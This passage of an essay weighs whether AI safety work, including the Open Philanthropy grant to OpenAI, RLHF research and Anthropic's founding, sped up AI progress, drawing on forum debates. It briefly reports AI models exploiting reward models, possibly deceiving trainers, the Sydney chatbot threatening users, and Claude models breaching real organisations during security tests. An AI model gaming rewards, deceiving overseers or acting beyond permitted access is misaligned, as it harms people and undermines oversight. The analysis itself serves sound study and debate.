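Hoffman published his criticism within weeks. He argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, a second strong company made a race more likely. DeepMind could stop to check its work if it had a comfortable lead, but might not dare to if a competitor was close behind. OpenAI's publications would also help other competitors catch up.

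Hoffman thought the research was more likely irrelevant to superintelligence. In that case, publishing it was a public service, but presenting it as a route to safe AI drew money, talent and attention away from people who worked on the real problem. The grant was larger than the funder's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. It would also take up much of Karnofsky's time for AI safety.

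Commenters disputed the idea of a two-company race. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups before OpenAI existed. One reader argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race by alarming governments in Asia. That is a fair defence of OpenAI, but it does little to defend the people who helped to start both companies, because they share responsibility for AlphaGo too.

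Later events supported the first half of Hoffman's argument better than the half he thought more likely. *What just happened?* describes DeepMind as paying relatively little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT language models. Then Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, told his new colleagues that they were falling behind, and in 2020 helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Competition was not his only reason, since he also believed that safety research needed stronger models.

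Hoffman's essay matters for judging the decision as well as the result, because critics were already describing the danger of a race in 2017 and the funder could have considered it. The critics did not show that this danger outweighed the value of a board seat, and Hoffman wrote that he would not be surprised to change his mind. But a careful case for the grant needed at least a rough estimate of the harm.

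### What the board seat achieved

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Some observers speculate that Karnofsky recommended her.

It is hard to point to decisions that went differently because he was there. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in July 2023, in the forum thread Remmelt started, that the grant was quite likely the funder's best. He said it had made OpenAI easier to influence and led to more emphasis on alignment, but he did not name a decision that the seat had changed.

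Another participant pointed to OpenAI's announcement that month that it would devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. A third, Will Aldred, noticed that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. He cited growth of about 4.2 times a year in the computing power used for training. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 311 times as much after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be roughly 0.06% of the total. The announcement came two years after Karnofsky left, so it is weak evidence about his influence.

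Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster AI leaves less time to prepare, but called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He saw the grant as a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

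OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner was among the directors who voted to remove him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director whom observers associated with AI safety, left the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, which is more power than most donors get, but they lacked the support to make the dismissal last. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm, and both Microsoft, a large investor, and the employees, whose shares were worth a great deal, had reasons to want Altman back. While the outcome was still open, one forum commenter worried that Altman would either start a less careful company or return and remove the safety-minded directors, and the second happened.

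The seat may still have had value at the start. For a few days, traders on prediction markets thought Altman might plausibly stay away, and if he had, people would now describe the grant very differently. But this kind of influence can decay. The funder bought its seat when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, and the seat lost much of its power as other people's money came in.

### A 0.001% speed-up against 5% more alignment

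In Remmelt's thread, Nick Laing and Greenblatt also disagreed about how to weigh the grant's harm against its benefit. Laing objected that neither the funder nor Greenblatt had mentioned acceleration. Even if the grant had sped up the race by only 0.001%, he wrote, it could still be strongly net negative. Greenblatt replied that it would be an "amazingly good trade" if the grant made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment.

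Greenblatt is clearly right on those numbers. In the earlier model, dangerous AI is eight years away, and 0.001% of that time is about 42 minutes. Laing then suggested that a 0.1% speed-up, about three days in the model, would do more harm than the 5% did good, but he said he was uncertain enough that a decent counterargument would change his mind.

Greenblatt did not believe the 0.001% either. He thought the true figure was far higher, mainly because many of OpenAI's staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He guessed that these people had brought advanced AI six months to three years closer, and noted that his estimate was higher than most people's. He thought the $30 million grant had a tiny effect by comparison, and that most of them would have worked at OpenAI without it.

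The outcome therefore depends on how much of the staff's effect the grant caused, for example by making OpenAI look like a respectable place for people worried about AI to work. It also depends on what "5% more focused" means. Suppose OpenAI averages 500 researchers over the eight years, a tenth of them work on alignment, and the whole safety field has 1,000 people. The field gains 25 people if the grant moves 5% of all OpenAI's researchers into alignment, but only 2.5 if it enlarges the alignment staff by 5%.

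If only the total amount of work matters, the break-even speed-up in the earlier model is about 71 days for 25 people and 7 days for 2.5 people. The table shows what share of the staff's speed-up the grant would need to have caused to cancel its benefit.

| Gain in alignment researchers | If staff sped up AI by 6 months | If staff sped up AI by 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39% | 6.5% |
| 2.5 | 4% | 0.7% |

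Someone who attributes 5% of the staff's effect to the grant would conclude that the grant did good in the top row and harm in the bottom row. Nobody has measured this percentage. Measuring it would require evidence about individual careers, such as how many people joined OpenAI because the field's largest funder had endorsed it, and how much difference each of them made. The size of the grant is little evidence of either.

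### The same grant at four levels of difficulty

If alignment is easy, the main danger is a reckless company. Buying a board seat is then a sensible safeguard, because directors can question a release or replace the person who insists on it. The events of November 2023 therefore count most heavily against the grant at this level of difficulty.

The grant looks best at the middle level. Extra alignment researchers matter most there, and some of them could only do the work inside a company with large models. The table applies most directly to this case, and the grant looks beneficial if it caused only a small part of the staff's speed-up.

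At the hard level, the researchers in the model had only 18 days to spare. The grant would use up those days if it caused a tenth of a six-month speed-up or a sixtieth of a three-year one. This assumes that OpenAI sped up whatever was limiting AI progress, and there is some evidence that it did. *What just happened?* argues in hindsight that language models were a crucial bottleneck, and OpenAI took them seriously before DeepMind did.

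If nobody can solve alignment in time, each additional leading company makes it harder to agree on a halt, because one more group of investors, staff and customers would lose from it. But campaigners for a halt can quote company leaders who admit that their products may be catastrophically dangerous, and rivals with no interest in AI safety might not have admitted this. It is unclear which effect is larger.

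### How widely to assign credit and blame

The argument over the two companies revived in March 2026, after a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. In an appendix, the grantmaker, whose job is to fund such work, offered a personal best guess that the field's harms had "likely been substantially outweighed" by its benefits, but did not go into detail.

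A commenter replied that this kind of work led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter wrote that field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far if one counts those foundings, but that it was not clear one should.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that this was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits just as broadly. Those benefits include a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and a body of ideas that people around the world now use to decide what to do about AI. He thought these might outweigh the harm from acceleration.

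Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a LessWrong post, credited to Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace, which said the movement had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The post expressed a preference, with much uncertainty, for a world in which none of the three companies existed. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted it, was impressed by that influence and judged it more favourably.

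Habryka's rule is right but incomplete. A critic who blames the movement for OpenAI because Musk had absorbed its ideas must also credit it for legislators who absorbed them. But the harm and the benefit do not necessarily cancel out, because each has to be compared with what would have happened without the movement. Other people might have founded similar companies and raised the same alarm later, say, by a year. The verdict depends on which delay would have been longer and which would have mattered more.

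Broad counting also removes a common excuse. OpenAI's defenders can say that DeepMind would have pressed ahead anyway, and DeepMind's can say the same about OpenAI. That reply may work for either company, but not for a movement that helped to start both, because the movement's effect has to be compared with a world in which it helped neither. *What just happened?* makes a similar point about researchers who justified their work by saying that someone else would do it, when that other person was often another safety-minded researcher at a rival company.

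Another participant in the 2026 exchange doubted that the acceleration had taken away much useful time. This commenter thought that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks "more blindly" and with less time to prepare usefully. That is possible, but some of the benefit would then come from warning people about a danger that the movement itself had brought closer, which is a smaller benefit than if the movement had played no part in the danger.

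Habryka also argued that there are large differences between kinds of field-building that the total doesn't show. He expects field-building to do harm when it funnels people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and to do good when it puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. The 2017 grant does badly on this test because it tied the field's largest funder to a company that was trying to build transformative AI, and made it easier for people who worried about AI to take jobs there.

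## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the same year as the OpenAI grant, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. Estimates of how much ChatGPT and the work behind it sped up AI progress range from a few days to nearly four months.

### How the method works

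In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and a formula called the reward function scores the results. This works well for a game with points but much less well for a task like cleaning a table, because the programmer will probably leave something out of the formula, and the robot can then learn to score well without doing what the programmer wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's choices. Their method has three steps, which they repeat throughout training:

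1. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices.
3. The program practises on its own and learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b). With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit their choices. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

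The reward model saves a lot of labour because it can score behaviour that no person has watched. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although the researchers did not know how to write a formula for one.

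The reward model is also the weak point, since it only estimates what people like. A program can learn behaviour that the model scores highly but people would reject. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting new comparisons during training, so people could mark down such behaviour as it appeared.

### What safety researchers wanted it for

Paul Christiano gives his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it on those judgements. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people might misjudge the consequences of an action, or because a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it.

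Christiano wanted researchers to work on those problems, but before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements would take too much labour to be practical. He hoped a working version of RLHF would change their minds.

The planned next step was scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. By about 2018, researchers had three main proposals. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer, and a new model learns from the combined answer. In Geoffrey Irving's debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. In Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, previously trained AI assistants help people evaluate the next system. All three need a way to train a model on a limited number of expensive judgements, which RLHF provides.

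### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Irving started a team at OpenAI to apply RLHF to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. After he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT. It started as GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web text. Such a model may answer a question with more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions.

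The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used 31,000 prompts to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty for drifting too far from the supervised version limited the language model's chances of exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

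In the main test, labellers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

Many of the test prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were similar for prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Labellers who had not produced training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

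Some of the improvement was clearly in safety. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked them to be respectful, although they did not improve significantly on tests of bias. But the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation, so the training favoured the quality that customers most obviously pay for.

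OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT had become the default for customers, and described this as the first use of its alignment research in its product. It said the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and used less than 2% of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training. It also warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse.

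Meanwhile, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman presented this as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. This argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

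In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies to train a reward model. The underlying model had finished its original training in early 2022.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) reports that the team saw the launch as a risky bet, and that some people wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Microsoft, which had a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, was soon building the technology into Office and its search engine, Bing.

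DeepMind took a similar path with Sparrow, a chatbot that it trained with RLHF and presented as alignment research. Irving led Sparrow's development, and Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Demis Hassabis expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

### Would supervised training have been enough?

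Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after the launch. He argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' income, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful.

This claim baffled Oliver Habryka, who wrote in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano answered that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. In his view, it succeeded mainly because anyone could easily use it and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably by the release of GPT-4.

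The InstructGPT experiment offers some evidence against Christiano's view. Ngo cites the finding that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a larger model, but he mistakenly says the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, when it was plain GPT-3. The comparison with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model is more relevant, and labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage for RLHF, but it doesn't show how many people would have used a chatbot trained without RLHF.

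OpenAI later gave developers text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated answers, and then text-davinci-003, which it trained with a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. Another commenter had been unimpressed by conversations with the older model and found ChatGPT much better from the first day. The models may also have learned from different data, which could explain some of the difference. Raters' judgements also shaped the older model, so the comparison does not show what OpenAI could have done without human feedback.

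Habryka saw stronger evidence in Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023. It insulted and threatened users, and the writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that supervised training produced a chatbot no company could sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

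RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better and less likely to embarrass OpenAI, but a popular chatbot might still have appeared within a year without it. OpenAI considered waiting for GPT-4, which supports Christiano's claim that public attention would soon have come anyway. However, GPT-4 would also have needed some training to make it a pleasant assistant.

### Days, weeks or months

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion invested in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano thought $10 billion was far too high until Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano then said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He estimated that skipping the ChatGPT release would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly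 because he thought the new money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment did.

In a footnote added later, Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by perhaps a few days. He guessed that this placed him among the hundred people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten.

In the earlier model, with 1,000 safety researchers and eight years until dangerous AI, the lost time does no net harm if only the total amount of safety work matters and the technique makes the researchers productive enough to make up for it.

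| Estimate | Time lost | Productivity gain needed over the remaining years |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work | A few days | About 0.1% |
| Christiano, for the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 0.2–1% |
| Habryka, for ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 2–4% |

Even on Habryka's estimates, RLHF would need to produce only a small gain, which it could plausibly do by giving the whole field better systems to study. But the gain counts only until someone else would have developed RLHF. If that would have taken two more years, RLHF would have to raise productivity by about 15% over that period to make up for a loss of sixteen weeks.

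A commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did neither good nor harm. Christiano replied that most science has its effect by making things happen sooner. That is right, and it applies to both the good and the harm. If rivals would soon have released a similar chatbot, inventing RLHF early did less harm, but it also did less good.

As with the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, many of these rivals belonged to the same circle. Christiano thought Schulman's team would have built something equally good without his work. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples from companies without close ties to Christiano's group. Sparrow doesn't qualify, because Irving had led RLHF work at OpenAI before joining DeepMind.

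### Usefulness as a form of acceleration

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written about AI risk, argued in 2023 that the problem goes beyond RLHF. He thought AI would still be getting only minor mentions in the newspapers if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to post racist messages. He compared practical alignment to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Those controls make the weapon usable, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

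Nielsen sees this as a dilemma. Practical work may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, but it also makes AI attractive to customers, investors and governments, which brings dangerous systems closer. He did not conclude that researchers should simply stop.

Supervised training on good dialogues would not escape this dilemma, because it also makes a model do what people want. Christiano argued that such training would have worked nearly as well. That is a reasonable defence of his own contribution, but it does not address Nielsen's point about practical alignment work in general. Christiano also argued more broadly that keeping AI unhelpful is a poor way to slow it down. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

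The analogy is imperfect, because a bad tax code hurts people every year, while an unhelpful chatbot mostly disappoints them. But he is right that usefulness differs from the abilities that would make an AI dangerous. RLHF made GPT-3 easier to use but taught it little that was new. It added to the danger mostly by helping to create a popular product, which attracted money and talent.

RLHF may also have contributed earlier by giving researchers a reason to build larger models. Dario Amodei led the scaling effort that produced GPT-3 and, according to Ngo, justified scaling partly as a way to help alignment research. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that when the team struggled to make models follow instructions, it decided to make the models stronger. Ngo believes that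 Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI.

Christiano himself thought that safety-minded people's involvement in training language models was a stronger argument for harm than RLHF was. If he is right, the table leaves out the larger part of the speed-up. A fair criticism of the research programme would include the extra scaling it motivated, but not the scaling that Amodei would have done anyway to keep OpenAI ahead.

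### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that going without RLHF would have gained less time than it seems, because it would have created an overhang, which is unused potential, such as hardware, money or untried methods, that could later cause a sudden jump in capability. People would have underestimated language models for longer, he said, and then rushed to invest once they realised their mistake. He would prefer the AI that transforms society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because spending that is already high has less room to jump.

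He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so reaching that stage sooner might be worthwhile if the stage then lasted longer. He claims only that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF, not that faster progress is good.

Suppose that a year of safety work in this final stage is worth five ordinary years. If dangerous AI is eight years away and the final stage lasts one year, the field does the equivalent of 12 ordinary years of work. Speeding up AI by three months reduces this to 11.75 if the final stage still lasts one year. But if the final stage also becomes 23 days longer, the total returns to 12, and anything beyond that is a gain.

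The question is therefore whether earlier progress lengthens the final stage, which it could do by using up a limited resource. If nobody could spend more than $100 billion on training a model, a company that had reached $10 billion would have only one tenfold increase left, while a company at $1 billion would have two. But if investors responded to the first company's success by building enough chip factories and power stations to raise the limit to $1 trillion, that company would again have two increases left, and it would already have the stronger model.

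Ngo thinks the second pattern is the normal one, because work done earlier lets people do more later. He also objects that people used the argument to defend speeding up one input, such as algorithms or investment, by assuming that something else would limit progress. As safety-minded people found reasons to speed up one input after another, fewer limits remained. He remembers Sam Altman arguing that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang, and later hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

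Recent investment figures fit Ngo's account better. He cites estimates that AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies' capital expenditure now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production. Situational Awareness, an investment firm linked to the AI safety world, has also put $400 million into trying to break a bottleneck in chip production. Early success seems to have attracted money that is raising the limits on AI, so it did not merely use up a fixed supply.

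Christiano could still be partly right despite these figures. Spending on this scale cannot grow a hundredfold in a few years, so the investment rush from a low base that he wanted to avoid is now less likely. The figures also don't show how much companies would have spent without ChatGPT.

But the new hardware could itself create an overhang. Some researchers, including Christiano according to Ngo, take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon improve AI software so quickly that progress surges without new chips. Each improvement could then run immediately on all the hardware companies have already bought. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that anyone who does can no longer defend earlier progress as a way to reduce the hardware overhang. That seems right, since the overhang argument is strongest if hardware will remain the main limit and earlier spending does little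 to expand the supply of it, but recent investment makes the second condition hard to believe.

### Whether the method scales

RLHF has scaled very well as a way to make products, but that doesn't show that it can supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the training had no source of truth and that trainers' preference for longer answers had made the model wordy. People could see the wordiness and correct it. But if a future system wrote software with a flaw that no reviewer could find, reviewers would reward the flawed program along with the good ones.

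Like most people in this debate, Christiano doesn't expect plain RLHF to be enough for systems far more capable than people. The disagreement is about when it will fail and whether improved versions can replace it in time. Christiano thinks most of the arguments for failure apply only to AI above human level, perhaps far above it, so the method might work long enough for AI to help with alignment research. He considers it an open question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures, and thinks the existing arguments could justify putting the probability of this at 50%, but not at 90%.

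The methods Christiano planned as successors to RLHF have taken longer than he hoped. He expected debate and related methods to show interesting results with fairly small versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He conceded that this was the best argument against his work having had much impact, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models.

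Ngo's judgement in 2026 is harsher. He writes of the promised next step, "To a first approximation, this next thing never came". He argues that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems instead of designing principled ways for people to verify how AI behaves. He expects further work on scalable oversight to produce valuable training data for current models but not to make much more capable models reliably safe, which would repeat the history of RLHF. Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, is more hopeful about using AI to help with alignment.

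### RLHF at each level of difficulty

If alignment is easy, RLHF and similar methods may be much of the solution. But companies wanted RLHF for their products and would probably have developed it before they built dangerous systems, so inventing it early added little safety. In this case, its main effect was on how companies behave. Habryka worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, and he considered such large corporations less careful than the existing AGI labs.

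The case for RLHF is strongest at the middle level. RLHF gave researchers a working method whose failures they could study, and small gains would be enough to offset the lost weeks. Early RLHF was a real safety gain as well as a commercial one if its successors can supervise more capable systems before those systems become dangerous. Otherwise, its main lasting effect was to speed up AI.

The dispute over weeks matters most at the hard level, where the theorists in the model had 18 days to spare. They could lose the few days that Christiano attributes to his own work and still finish, but not Habryka's eight weeks, even if RLHF caused only half of them. Christiano's range for the ChatGPT release, one to four weeks, includes values below and above 18 days.

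If nobody can solve alignment in time, a technique that makes current models pleasant and obedient mostly brings the danger closer and may also reassure people. The best argument for it is that it alerted the public and governments to AI sooner, through ChatGPT, which Christiano considers plausibly good. Habryka expected regulation to become much harder once Microsoft and Google both committed to the race. Another commenter replied that large companies often support rules that burden smaller competitors, and might accept slower progress in exchange for a secure lead. Such rules would reduce the danger only if they also slowed the leading companies.

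## Anthropic and safety research inside AI companies

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with former colleagues. It is the clearest case in which people who feared advanced AI built a frontier company, one whose models are among the most capable in the world. Many safety researchers now work at Anthropic or one of its competitors, so the argument over Anthropic is also about whether they should work at such companies.

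### Why the founders wanted frontier models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at least partly because they worried about AGI and about how OpenAI operated, according to ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be*. Some early investors also worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, who had also put seed money into DeepMind, led the 2021 round in which Moskovitz invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and a major donor to effective altruist causes, led a $580 million round in 2022, about six months before his exchange FTX collapsed.

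In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a major reason it existed was its belief that safety research needs frontier models. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, as Christiano had found with debate. Anthropic added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need them to prove it.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to found another company that builds them, because researchers could also get access by joining an existing company. Anthropic answered that the work needs an institution that puts safety first and can quickly build new safety research into real systems.

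### Holding back, then leading

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress. Ngo, though critical of the company, credits it with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. An earlier release might have started the investment rush about half a year sooner.

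*What just happened?* says that Amodei intended Anthropic not to advance capabilities but never discussed this intention publicly. Ngo thinks a public statement would have made it much easier for employees and other safety researchers to object when Anthropic began pushing the frontier. As of his writing in 2026, no employee had publicly resigned over the change. Anthropic's published position in 2023 was narrower than the reported intention, since a company can keep its methods secret and still build the strongest model. Anthropic had arguably built the strongest model by September 2026, since Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index.

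In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly committed to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge with this exception gives little protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, though Anthropic can argue that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful.

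Anthropic has still stopped some work. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This was a setback for a company racing its competitors, though a much smaller one than halting all training would have been.

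Amodei has meanwhile asked for limits on the whole industry. The Decoder reported in June that he wanted mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

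Altman might have ignored the same proposal from a charity, so this is some evidence for Anthropic's theory that a leading company can influence its rivals. Ngo complains that Amodei's earlier scaling work at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic now says it must take part in, which could also be true. If Amodei's proposals produce a real slowdown, they could make up for some or all of the time lost because of Anthropic, but so far they have produced only promises.

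It is also hard to say how much time that was. Without Anthropic, its founders might have gone on scaling models at OpenAI, in which case the company sped up progress less than one would infer from its products. But one commenter on Ngo's essay thought that if safety-minded people had refused to do capabilities work at all, most of Anthropic's staff would be working on alignment, whereas about 90% now work on capabilities. The percentage is a guess, and many of those employees might never have gone into safety research.

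### The case for taking a safety job at an AI company

A safety researcher inside an AI company can influence how it tests and releases its models, study them early, and fix problems that outsiders learn about later. 80,000 Hours has defended such jobs for these reasons and thinks that even a role outside the safety team can be the best career step for some people.

If a researcher worried about safety turns down a job at an AI company, someone else will usually take it. One forum commenter argued that even capabilities jobs are therefore probably worth taking, because the replacement would do the work about as well and care less about safety. The commenter added that colleagues find it harder to dismiss concerns from an engineer than from a member of the safety team, whose job is to raise them. This reasoning works best for jobs with many qualified applicants. An unusually good researcher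 would speed up the company's progress more than a replacement would.

Some evidence suggests that employees can change an AI company's practices. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, commenting on *What just happened?*, recalled that around 2018 the company steered researchers away from discussing extinction risk. They were supposed to say that such fears came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because a team of experts was building it. Relaxing this rule took months of internal campaigning. The commenter said that the arrival of researchers such as Geoffrey Irving helped, but so did growing public acceptance of the subject.

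Employees can also warn the public. The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then spoke out about its conduct. Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment in Prague, pointed out that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo might never have joined OpenAI, in which case hardly anyone would have noticed him. People who join and become compliant are also much less visible than the few who leave and speak out. Ngo thinks most of OpenAI's alignment staff became worse at dealing with such pressure.

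### The case against, and the replies

Remmelt (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that taking such a job does more harm than good on average. He thinks safety researchers can't keep up with the growing complexity of the models and that their techniques help companies sell more general systems. He adds that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them, and that competition changes the job after someone has accepted it. His examples are DeepMind's merger with the more commercial Google Brain and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. An employee whose manager moves them to product work can accept the change or leave.

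Remmelt's most interesting argument is that a respected safety team makes an AI company look safer much faster than it makes the company safer. AI companies need the goodwill of recruits, customers and politicians, and such a team helps them get it. He thinks outsiders then let the company go further than they would have if they had seen the danger.

One critic replied that this would mean it is better for companies to spend less on safety, and that he would need strong arguments to believe such a surprising claim. He also doubted that outsiders can tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, a good researcher who declines to join makes the company less safe without hurting its reputation. Remmelt called this a fair argument.

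It is a strong reply to Remmelt's advice to individuals, but a weaker one to organised refusal. Remmelt wanted 80,000 Hours to stop recommending these jobs and explain why, and outsiders would notice if it did. He complained that its job board listed commercial roles at AI companies as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, and that most readers would apply without reading the warnings it gave elsewhere. 80,000 Hours removed one engineering post that he had questioned and kept most of the others. Another commenter asked whether such listings improve the companies' reputations by association with a charity. They probably do, to some extent, and the recommendation does that harm whoever gets the job.

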